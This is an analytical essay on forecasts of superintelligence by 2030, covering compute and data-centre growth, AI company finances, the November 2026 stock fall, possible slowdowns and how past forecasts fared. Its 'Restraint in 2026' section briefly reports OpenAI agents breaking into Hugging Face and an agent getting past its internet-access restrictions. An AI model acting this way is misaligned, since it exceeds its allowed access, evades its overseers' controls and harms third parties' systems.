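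A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. Adding researchers doesn't help with a step that has to wait for the previous one.

*AI 2027* gives median dates of November 2027 for a superintelligent AI researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence. If expertise in even one field required consecutive 18-month studies starting in November 2027, one study would delay superintelligence to May 2029, two to November 2030, and three to May 2032. A forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2030 could therefore still be correct if two such studies were needed, but not if three were.

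AI may not need new experiments to meet this condition. The usual definitions of superintelligence compare AI with the best human experts, who also rely on the experiments done so far. An AI that had read all the published biology and reasoned about it better than anyone could be the world's best biologist even if it had not yet discovered a drug.

The need for new experiments limits an AI's ability in biology only if it can't learn from existing records the judgement that biologists gain in the laboratory. Many failed experiments are never published, and a technician may notice that a cell culture looks wrong without being able to explain why. Companies could supply some of this knowledge by buying laboratory records and paying specialists to explain their decisions. A reader of *When Decades Become Days* doubted that AI could avoid slow experiments, arguing that superhuman progress in each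 field requires its own experiments.

### Ability and its effects

Mowshowitz separates the time until an AI has a particular ability from the time until it changes the physical world. Objections to short timelines often combine the two. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management quoted in Antena 3's Romanian news report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, says that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI to have many more practical skills, which is a point about ability. He also says that the enormous inertia of the real world will delay complete social change, which is a point about effects.

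| Objection | Does it delay the ability? | Does it delay the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs need years of trials | No, unless AI needs the results to learn | Yes |
| Robots and factories take time to build | No, for intellectual work | Yes |
| Companies and governments adopt AI slowly | Possibly | Yes |
| Some judgement comes only from practice | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can quickly score good work in a field | Yes | Yes |

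Slow adoption could delay AI that is capable in every field, because using AI produces data it can learn from. Kokotajlo thinks learning from a company's whole fleet of working agents might make up for AI's need for so many examples. If few hospitals use the agents, the agents will learn little about hospital work.

Objections that AI will be slow to affect the world don't count against a forecast of superintelligence in a data centre. Slow progress in robotics today is consistent with Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which superintelligence comes before the advances in robotics. But slow effects make the ability harder to confirm. If a company announced in 2028 that its AI was better than any chief executive, the AI might have to run companies for years before anyone could tell whether this was true.

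### How a definition adds or removes a condition

The AI Futures Project's working definition of TED-AI is an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. If an AI matched the top experts by 2029 in all remote jobs except long-term investing and a few others where results take many years, and those exceptions made up 4% of remote jobs, it would qualify as TED-AI. It would not meet Patel's standard for superintelligence, which adds the condition that AI must be at least as good as the best experts in every field, including those with the slowest feedback.

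A definition that covers all jobs also requires capable robots. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines outperforming people at every possible task was 2047, but the median date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Outperforming people at every task sounds at least as demanding as automating every occupation, so the 69-year difference probably partly reflects how the questions were worded.

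The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence also requires the AI to exceed the best human by twice the margin that separates the best human from a typical professional. *When Decades Become Days* mentions an argument that there may be little room to do better than people at forecasting or persuasion. If so, an AI could be as good as possible at both and still not meet the definition.

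## Fourth and fifth conditions: enough chips, power and money, and no slowdown

The first three conditions are about what AI can learn to do. The other two depend on chip factories, lenders and governments.

AI companies need computing power to train models and test ideas. In short forecasts, they also need it to run the AI copies that would do the research. Progress up to 2026 came as the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Anyone who extends that progress to 2029 assumes that supply will keep growing at a similar rate or that better software will make up the difference.

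### How fast the largest data centres have grown

Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The leading site had about 100,000 in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The table, based on a later Epoch AI timeline, shows the record-holders since then and those expected to follow.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents |
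|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 760,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | July 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

An elevenfold rise in two years means a doubling about every seven months, the same rate given in Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. But Epoch expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and the doubling time from Colossus 2 to Hyperion is about ten months.

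This gap covers most of 2027, the year the shortest forecasts give for a superhuman AI researcher. It doesn't rule those forecasts out, because a company can use several sites at once, and METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't depend on faster growth in training compute.

The world may already have enough chips to run very many copies of an AI that can do research. Benjamin Todd estimated in early 2026 that one H100 chip can run about ten GPT-5-level workers, and that all the world's computing power could run about 100 million (Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). At that rate, the Colossus 2 data center alone could run 11 million. An AI good enough to do research would probably need more computing power per copy than GPT-5, and most of the world's chips are already being used to serve customers. Even so, a chip shortage seems more likely to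 delay training such an AI than to prevent a company from running many copies of it.

### What could limit supply before 2030

Prices already show some scarcity. Todd writes that the cost of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. A company wouldn't normally pay that premium if it could get enough capacity otherwise.

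Memory chips are one possible cause. An AI chip needs fast memory to hold the model it is running, and only a few companies make that memory. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos* cites some estimates that Nvidia and the memory maker Micron alone produced a third of the third-quarter profit growth of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Profits that large suggest that buyers are competing for a limited supply. New memory factories take years to build, so they can't relieve a shortage in 2027 unless work on them has already begun.

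Electricity is harder to move than chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 at 946. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, so outsiders can't be sure which site is the largest.

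Construction has also fallen behind schedule. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, only about 3%, because other companies were late in delivering capacity (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Meta's lease payments for two large sites in Louisiana and Texas will start in 2028 and 2029, which gives an idea of how long the biggest projects take.

### Who is paying

Most of the money comes from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The table shows their combined capital spending, mainly on data centres and the chips inside them. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Quartz (2026), and the 2026 figure comes from the companies' guidance, which Fitzgerald collects.

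| Year | Capital spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $224 billion | |
| 2025 | $413 billion | 84% |
| 2026 (guidance) | $720–740 billion | about 77% |
| 2027 (outside estimates) | $1,000–1,163 billion | about 37–59% |

Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports the higher estimate, which is the top of Bank of America's range and may include other companies.

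Spending can't keep growing at 80% a year for long. If the four companies kept up that rate until 2029, they would spend about $4.3 trillion that year and $9.1 trillion in total from 2025. For comparison, *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*, by Romm, Ember and Smith, cites some estimates that put all investment in AI at up to $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Supply can keep growing even if spending grows more slowly. If computing power gets 30% cheaper each year, as it did before 2026, and spending rises by only 37% a year, the amount companies can buy still roughly doubles each year.

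The companies are running short of their own cash. Free cash flow, the money left from a company's operations after capital spending, fell from $36 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45 billion a year later for Google, Meta and Amazon combined, according to the Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. They can borrow or sell shares instead, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion. But raising money this way depends on investors continuing to believe that the spending will pay off.

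In the third quarter, cloud sales more than doubled at Google, to $30.7 billion, and rose 39% at Amazon, to $46 billion (Business Standard, *AI capex boom*, 2026). Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, took in $33.2 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Together, the three companies had about $110 billion in cloud sales, not all of it from AI, and $175 billion in capital spending that quarter. Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' remarks to investors and found none from Amazon or Google. If they are building for ordinary cloud customers, doubts about superintelligence won't stop the construction, though weak demand from those customers might.

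Anthropic's accounts are a more direct test of whether AI itself can be profitable. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third, when costs also jumped. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by 4.6, slightly below the five- to sevenfold yearly growth that the AI Futures Project assumed when it used revenue to forecast when the automated coder would arrive.

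Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The commitments run as far as 2045, but they equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing, which depends on its models becoming much more useful.

### The market fall of November 2026

A stock market decline tested investors' patience in the autumn. The S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October, when its companies were worth about $70 trillion. *Doesn't answer the big questions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the index had fallen more than 11% by 20 November, a loss of roughly $8 trillion. In the last week of the decline, Nvidia lost 23% of its value and Micron nearly 24%.

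One cause, the resignation of Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, had little to do with the economics of AI. He resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, including one with a woman whom American intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China. The board reinstated him on 23 November (NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026)). Nvidia's shares rose by about a third that day, and the S&P 500 recovered about $3 trillion.

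But Huang's departure can't explain the whole fall. The four big spenders had lost about $900 billion in market value in late October, after reporting their results. On 5 November, a week before he resigned, AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described heavy losses for companies tied to data centres. His return didn't end the losses either. Two days later, Nvidia had lost almost half of its gain, and the S&P 500 had fallen in nine of the last ten sessions.

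Lenders may matter more than shareholders because much of the construction depends on debt. Bonds that the data-centre company CoreWeave issued in April were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar by 25 November, which means buyers saw a serious risk of not being repaid in full. Nvidia also lends to and invests in its biggest customers. *Huang's Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade, but questions remain* (2026) notes that shares in companies Nvidia had invested in, including CoreWeave, rose when Huang returned but stayed below their level before he resigned. If Nvidia became less willing to finance its customers, they would buy fewer chips.

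One fund manager in NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama* said construction was already slowing and there were fewer sources of funding. He still liked the largest companies, which already own many data centres and could benefit if others build less.

Money was still available to the leading AI companies. Anthropic went public during the worst week of the fall, and its share price surged on the first day. At the prices in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company would have raised $56–62.5 billion before fees, enough to cover about six quarters of computing costs at the third-quarter rate.

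A loss of funding takes time to affect research. Most of the sites due to open in 2027 are under construction, and Google alone has signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments. A financial squeeze that began in late 2026 would therefore have little effect on a forecast for 2027. It could affect a forecast for 2030 much more, because companies would cancel or postpone data centres planned for 2029.

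### Remaking industry, or using the same chips better

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) objects to Aschenbrenner's forecast on physical grounds. He expected the most advanced models to run on 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, while a typical power plant supplies about one gigawatt. He thought natural gas from about 1,200 new wells could power even the 100-gigawatt cluster.

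The essay replies that wells are the easy part, because making far more of one advanced product requires making far more of all its components, and of the machines and materials needed to produce them. People also have to approve plans and move things, which is slow. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just planning its next particle collider. The essay concludes that nobody will build a 100-gigawatt cluster and a robot workforce within six years.

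Two and a half years later, its doubts about 2030 still look reasonable. The largest site uses about one gigawatt, so Aschenbrenner's schedule requires a hundredfold increase in about four years. Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and SoftBank, has a target of 10 gigawatts, and in May Quartz put its planned capacity at about seven. But companies have been about as willing to spend as he imagined. He expected the 10-gigawatt cluster to cost several hundred billion dollars, and four companies now spend more than that in a year, though across many sites.

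The essay doesn't dispute that AI will soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms, but argues that energy and data will then prevent an explosion. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion doesn't need the 100-gigawatt cluster, however, because it comes from better algorithms running on roughly the chips a company already has. At his estimate of a threefold gain in efficiency each year, software alone would deliver a hundredfold gain in 4.2 years, or in about two years at twice that pace.

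More chips and better software are therefore partly interchangeable, so rapid growth in chip supply isn't strictly required. Suppose there is a 70% chance that this growth continues to 2030, and that software gains would be enough in 40% of the futures where it doesn't. The chance of getting past this condition is then 70% + 30% × 40%, or 82%.

The 40% figure should not be too high, because a chip shortage would also slow the experiments that lead to better software. The software route also needs the existing data centres to stay open, so a company that can't pay its electricity bill or its lenders can't take either route.

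### What the assumption of no slowdown does to a probability

Many forecasts of superintelligence within a few years, like the one by Lifland and colleagues, are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their stated probabilities therefore leave out the chance of a slowdown, and a reader who wants an overall probability has to adjust for it.

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2030 a 60% chance if there is no slowdown, and there is a 70% chance of no slowdown. Multiplying the two gives a 42% chance that there is no slowdown and superintelligence arrives by 2030. Superintelligence might also arrive by then despite a slowdown, because the slowdown could come late or work badly. If the chance of that is 10% in the 30% of futures with a slowdown, it adds 3 percentage points, for a total of 45%. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

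| Chance of no slowdown | Total if a slowdown leaves no chance | Total if it leaves a 10% chance | Total if it leaves a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| 70% | 42% | 45% | 51% |
| 50% | 30% | 35% | 45% |

The stated forecast is 60% in every row, but whether superintelligence by 2030 is more likely than not depends on a judgement about politics that the forecaster may never have published.

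Whether a slowdown is "substantial" depends on the forecast date and on which companies slow down. If every leading company stopped for three months, a forecast for late 2027 would probably fail, while a forecast for 2030 might hardly change. A pause at one company might not change the date if a rival was about to get there first. The assumption covers only deliberate slowdowns, so the stated 60% should already allow for wars and financial crises.

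### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In July, a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it announced a broader pause after an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

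OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of what Mowshowitz calls alignment failures, meaning the model didn't reliably act as its developers intended. A day later it released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which hadn't caused the same alarm. OpenAI was willing to give up a major release over safety, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within weeks, in November. Pauses like these would have to become much longer, or spread to several companies, to affect a forecast for 2030.

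Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader appeal in an essay of 12 September, urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reports. METR, which was examining Anthropic at the time, found that progress there had roughly doubled, which gives no sign that the company had slowed down. Amodei was calling for companies to slow together, and each has a reason to wait for the others.

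An agreement to slow down needs a way to check that everyone is keeping to it. Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI published figures for how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, invited other companies to do the same, and proposed using these figures to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a company that was slowing down would show smaller falls in it. The measure would miss progress from later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent improvement in agents.

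The American government has helped companies cooperate without requiring them to slow down. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Trump described as morally binding. It permitted the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and called on them to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. By late November, the companies were preparing some joint guardrails. These steps could make a later slowdown easier to arrange, but none of them limits how capable the next model may be.

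### Reasons to expect no slowdown

Trump opposes a slowdown. On the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Romm and colleagues describe his policy as largely hands-off and report that he presents AI development as a contest between superpowers for economic and military supremacy.

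The president's part in Huang's return showed how far he would go to protect the boom. He said he had spoken to Nvidia's board and convinced it, and that the drop in the share price had made this easier. Asked whether the stock market had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." He acted within two weeks to stop a fall in AI shares, so he seems unlikely to order a pause that would cause a larger one. The ten largest American companies make up 40% of the S&P 500, and eight of them are technology companies.

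The other common argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead, but the evidence on computing power suggests that the United States has some margin. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. One site is weak evidence of a country's total capacity, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or learn from American models. But if the national gap is close to that large, a pause of a few months would not necessarily put China ahead.

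### War, recession and regulation

In 2026 there was a war with Iran, and oil stayed near $100 a barrel for much of the year, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq fall as Nvidia CEO’s exit rattles AI stocks*. The four largest AI spenders still increased their third-quarter capital spending by 84% from a year earlier. This is some evidence that an ordinary war or oil shock won't derail AI, but it isn't evidence about the effects of a war that cut off Taiwan's chips.

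A recession would slow AI progress mainly by cutting off funding, so a forecaster who has already counted a loss of funding under the fourth condition should not count it again under the fifth. Regulation looks like the slowest of the three risks to take effect. Some senators were calling for action on AI in November, but Congress would have to pass a law that the president opposes. A safety law might also require tests and reports without delaying the next model by much. A disaster could change the outlook for regulation within weeks.

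### Alarm and money arrive together

If the first three conditions were met, AI development would attract more money but also more efforts to slow it down, which would make the fourth condition more likely to hold and the fifth less likely.

Suppose the first three conditions are met in half of all futures. In those futures, there is a 90% chance of enough chips, power and money and a 65% chance of no slowdown. In the other half, the chances are 60% and 90%. The forecast depends only on the futures where the first three conditions are met. If the remaining two are otherwise independent, the chance of meeting both in those futures is 90% × 65%, or about 58%. Multiplying the overall averages, 75% and 77.5%, ignores the connection between the first three conditions and the last two, but also gives about 58%.

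The two errors cancel here only because of the numbers chosen. A forecaster who accounts for the money that success attracts but not the restraint it prompts would multiply 90% by 77.5% and get about 70%. One who accounts for the restraint but not the money would multiply 75% by 65% and get about 49%.

Money also directly affects the likelihood of a slowdown. The more pensions and government revenue depend on AI companies, the more a slowdown would cost, and the White House showed in November that it takes that cost into account. A much deeper fall in AI shares would make a pause easier for politicians to support, and would also leave companies with less to spend on the next data centres.

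## How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can fully score a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 until 2030, unless superintelligence comes sooner. So far, people can check only benchmark scores, company revenues and the early parts of a few scenarios. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post from about mid-2026, reviews Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts and shows how little has resolved. It lists AGI by 2027 as open, and the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending. It marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, since the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind.

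Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of several conditions have an even thinner track record. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast runs to 2043, and Silver's six stages, the most famous example with a known outcome, were about an election. Any comparison of this method with extending trends therefore has to rely on short-range forecasts, which favour trends because people tend to ask about things that someone already measures.

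### Predictions for the end of 2025

Around the beginning of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict how far AI would advance by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with what happened. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

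| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
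| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, and the reasons given by a few dozen forecasters suggest why. Some pointed to the test's difficulty rather than extending the existing trend. Many also thought companies would hesitate to report high scores because they might make their models look dangerous. In effect, these forecasters added the condition that a company must publish the result as well as achieve it, which made their forecasts worse.

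Extending a trend produced revenue forecasts that were too low. Many forecasters assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Specialists have also underestimated AI. Epoch AI mentions a study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts create biological threats. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that by July 2022 he "and the crowd" had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two older benchmarks. That was one reason he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

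Over longer periods, a forecaster can extend the wrong trend. In his review of a timelines model by Ajeya Cotra, Scott Alexander wrote that she came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed, he wrote, that algorithms improved by 30% a year, mainly because of one paper about a fairly easy task, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

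Over one year, extending a well-chosen trend has produced better forecasts than reasoning about obstacles, and most of the large errors about AI's abilities and revenue have been underestimates. These results are little help in judging a list of conditions for 2030, which might be right even if its author predicted every 2025 benchmark badly.

### Why good benchmark forecasts don't settle the question

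In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass all human workers by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but neither group was significantly more accurate. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when AI will do all human work. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about what the benchmarks mean. If both had given a particular score an 80% chance, that score would be no reason to favour either one's timeline.

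Forecasters can predict a benchmark score correctly without knowing when AI will be able to do the work the benchmark tracks. RE-Bench is the clearest case because METR designed it to track AI's ability to do AI research. A score of 0 means the AI has improved nothing, and 1 means it has matched a reference solution by human experts. The median forecaster expected AI to pass 1 in 2025, and it did, scoring 1.13. But the benchmark's seven problems cover only part of AI research, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents were still failing at most real research tasks of four to eight hours.

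Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models become more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as quickly as people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except on revenue, which grew faster than either group predicted.

### How the AI 2027 team graded its scenario

*AI 2027* gives a better test than a single benchmark because it contains dated predictions about many things. In early 2026 its authors graded the predictions for 2025. They gave each measurable quantity a pace, where 100% means it kept up with the scenario. For example, a quantity that took 12 months to change as much as it does in eight months of the scenario has a pace of 67%.

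Averaging by category gave 58–66%, which the paper summarises as about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The paper favours the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it treats as less informative than AI's abilities.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* then used the pace to stretch the scenario's calendar. In the scenario, the takeoff lasts through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the real takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The paper moved that window to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to account for expected slower growth in computing power and staff. Without that adjustment, using a different average for the pace would put the start in April 2028 (at 58%) or May 2027 (at 84%).

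One of AI 2027's misses was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was only 81%, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls this progress "surprisingly slow". The worst miss was the estimate of uplift, or how much AI speeds up research. Second Thoughts points out that uplift was at 17% of the predicted level and objects that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

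The authors reply that their starting figure was wrong. They wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI made programmers slower, and by late 2025 uplift had reached about the level they had assumed for early 2025. The 17% therefore seems to understate progress during the year, but it also means they had overestimated what AI could do when they started.

Most of *AI 2027*'s descriptions of 2025 were accurate. It predicted unreliable personal assistants that few people used, and coding agents that could save programmers hours or days. However, it predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, while *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that the actual lead was zero to two months.

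In August 2026, they graded the scenario again and got 70–90%. Kokotajlo used about 75%, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027. Some of the improvement came from changing the set of predictions. They dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted, and began grading public and internal uplift separately.

Lifland and colleagues say their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. They also predicted that the Chinese government would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026 and that the leading American company would be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff. Neither seems to have happened.

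By November, METR's study had reversed the assessment of how much AI was speeding up progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup at Anthropic had reached a level that the scenario reaches five months later. Less than a year earlier, the scenario had done worst on a closely related measure. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly, but both estimates were also poor. All the predictions graded so far concern the period before the takeoff, and the takeoff is the part of the scenario that critics find hardest to believe.

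### How the authors' dates moved

The table shows the two best-known authors' median forecasts from AI Futures Project and its later updates. The milestone changes partway down because the 2026 updates mostly give forecasts for the automated coder.

| Stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
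| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 two months before the scenario came out. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much work would remain after AI had passed the benchmarks, though he suspected that slower gains from pretraining had also shaped his intuitions. Lifland's models forecast the superhuman coder for 2027 and 2028, but he chose 2030 because the models might be wrong. He forecast TED-AI for a year after that.

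In July 2025, Lifland added two years to his forecast because of corrections to the model and METR's study of programmers. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August, around the time of a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he largely shared. By November he thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland moved his forecast to 2035 after seeing early results from the group's new model, in which AI helped research less before it fully automated coding.

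The April 2026 update brought the dates forward again, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than the authors had assumed. The AI Futures Project adds that coding agents had become far more useful and popular. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

In August, extrapolations from coding speed-up and revenue agreed with the one from time horizons, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast another month earlier because the scenario's grade had improved. The group also clarified that its dates now assumed AI would develop as fast as technically possible. Earlier updates had been unclear about this, so some of the apparent change since 2025 may come from a change in what was being forecast.

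The largest revision came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In August, Lifland had predicted that the automated coder would arrive in January 2030. Less than three months later, he thought a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and now also expected it in 2027.

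### The scenario that was "postponed"

In November 2025, Kokotajlo's rough date was "around 2030". That month, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not come in 2027 or at any other time in President Trump's second term, and that American policy and investment rested on a myth. In January, Malcolm Murray told reporters that many other people had also lengthened their timelines over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3.

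Newspapers made the delay look bigger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the forecast for AI that can code by itself moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the new date for superintelligence is 2034. AI Futures Project complained that such articles compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo a prediction that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median date for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) had moved later by about two and a half years.

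Kokotajlo and his co-authors began moving their dates forward again within five months of Marcus's article, and after a year they were back at 2027. This doesn't show that Marcus was wrong about AGI, because they have only changed a forecast and nobody has built the AI. For the same reason, Kokotajlo's earlier move to 2030 was not good evidence that Marcus was right. Marcus's prediction about Trump's term stays open until January 2029.

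### Other changes of mind in November

AI's progress in mathematics had persuaded Patel, and according to Mother Jones, some other observers who used to be more sceptical of a runaway acceleration have partly changed their minds. Zvi Mowshowitz changed his view only a little because he had already made most of the shift, and he wonders why others needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up about six weeks earlier.

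Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but on 22 November, 17 days after METR published them, he warned in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. METR studied whether AI can automate AI research, but many people with long timelines doubt a different step, from automated research to expertise in every field, and the study has no evidence about that. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

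### Responsive or too sensitive?

The revisions might mean that the forecasters were learning from evidence, or that their method is so sensitive to recent data that its dates carry little information. Changing a forecast is not itself a mistake, and most of the 2026 changes followed new measurements. The forecasters had moved their dates both earlier and later. They also gave wide ranges. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A median can move by several years within a range like Lifland's without contradicting the earlier forecast.

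Kokotajlo's dates for AGI have also been steadier than the headlines suggest. Between 2018 and November 2020 he moved from about 2070 to 2030, but since then his medians have stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. If he were always predicting AGI in ten years, his date would be 2036 by now.

A few uncertain inputs have caused large changes in forecasts. In late 2025, a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research pushed forecast dates later. METR's higher estimate, drawn from a single company, then brought them back to 2027. Mowshowitz asks forecasters who changed their dates in November, "Are you this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph?"

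A rough check for overreaction is to add up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability for one event until the outcome is known. For someone who uses evidence well, the total should on average equal p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For example, a forecaster might give TED-AI by the end of 2028 a 50% chance, later 30%, and then 65%. These figures are guesses, but Kokotajlo's medians for April 2025, January 2026 and November 2026 suggest something similar.

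For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the squared changes in probability should add up to 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, on average by the time the answer is known. The two changes so far add up to 0.16, and someone now at 65% should expect another 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.23. That makes 0.39, about one and a half times the average. A good forecaster can exceed the average by chance, so a single series of revisions is only weak evidence of overreaction. A proper test would use the forecasters' actual probabilities at each revision, for many events.

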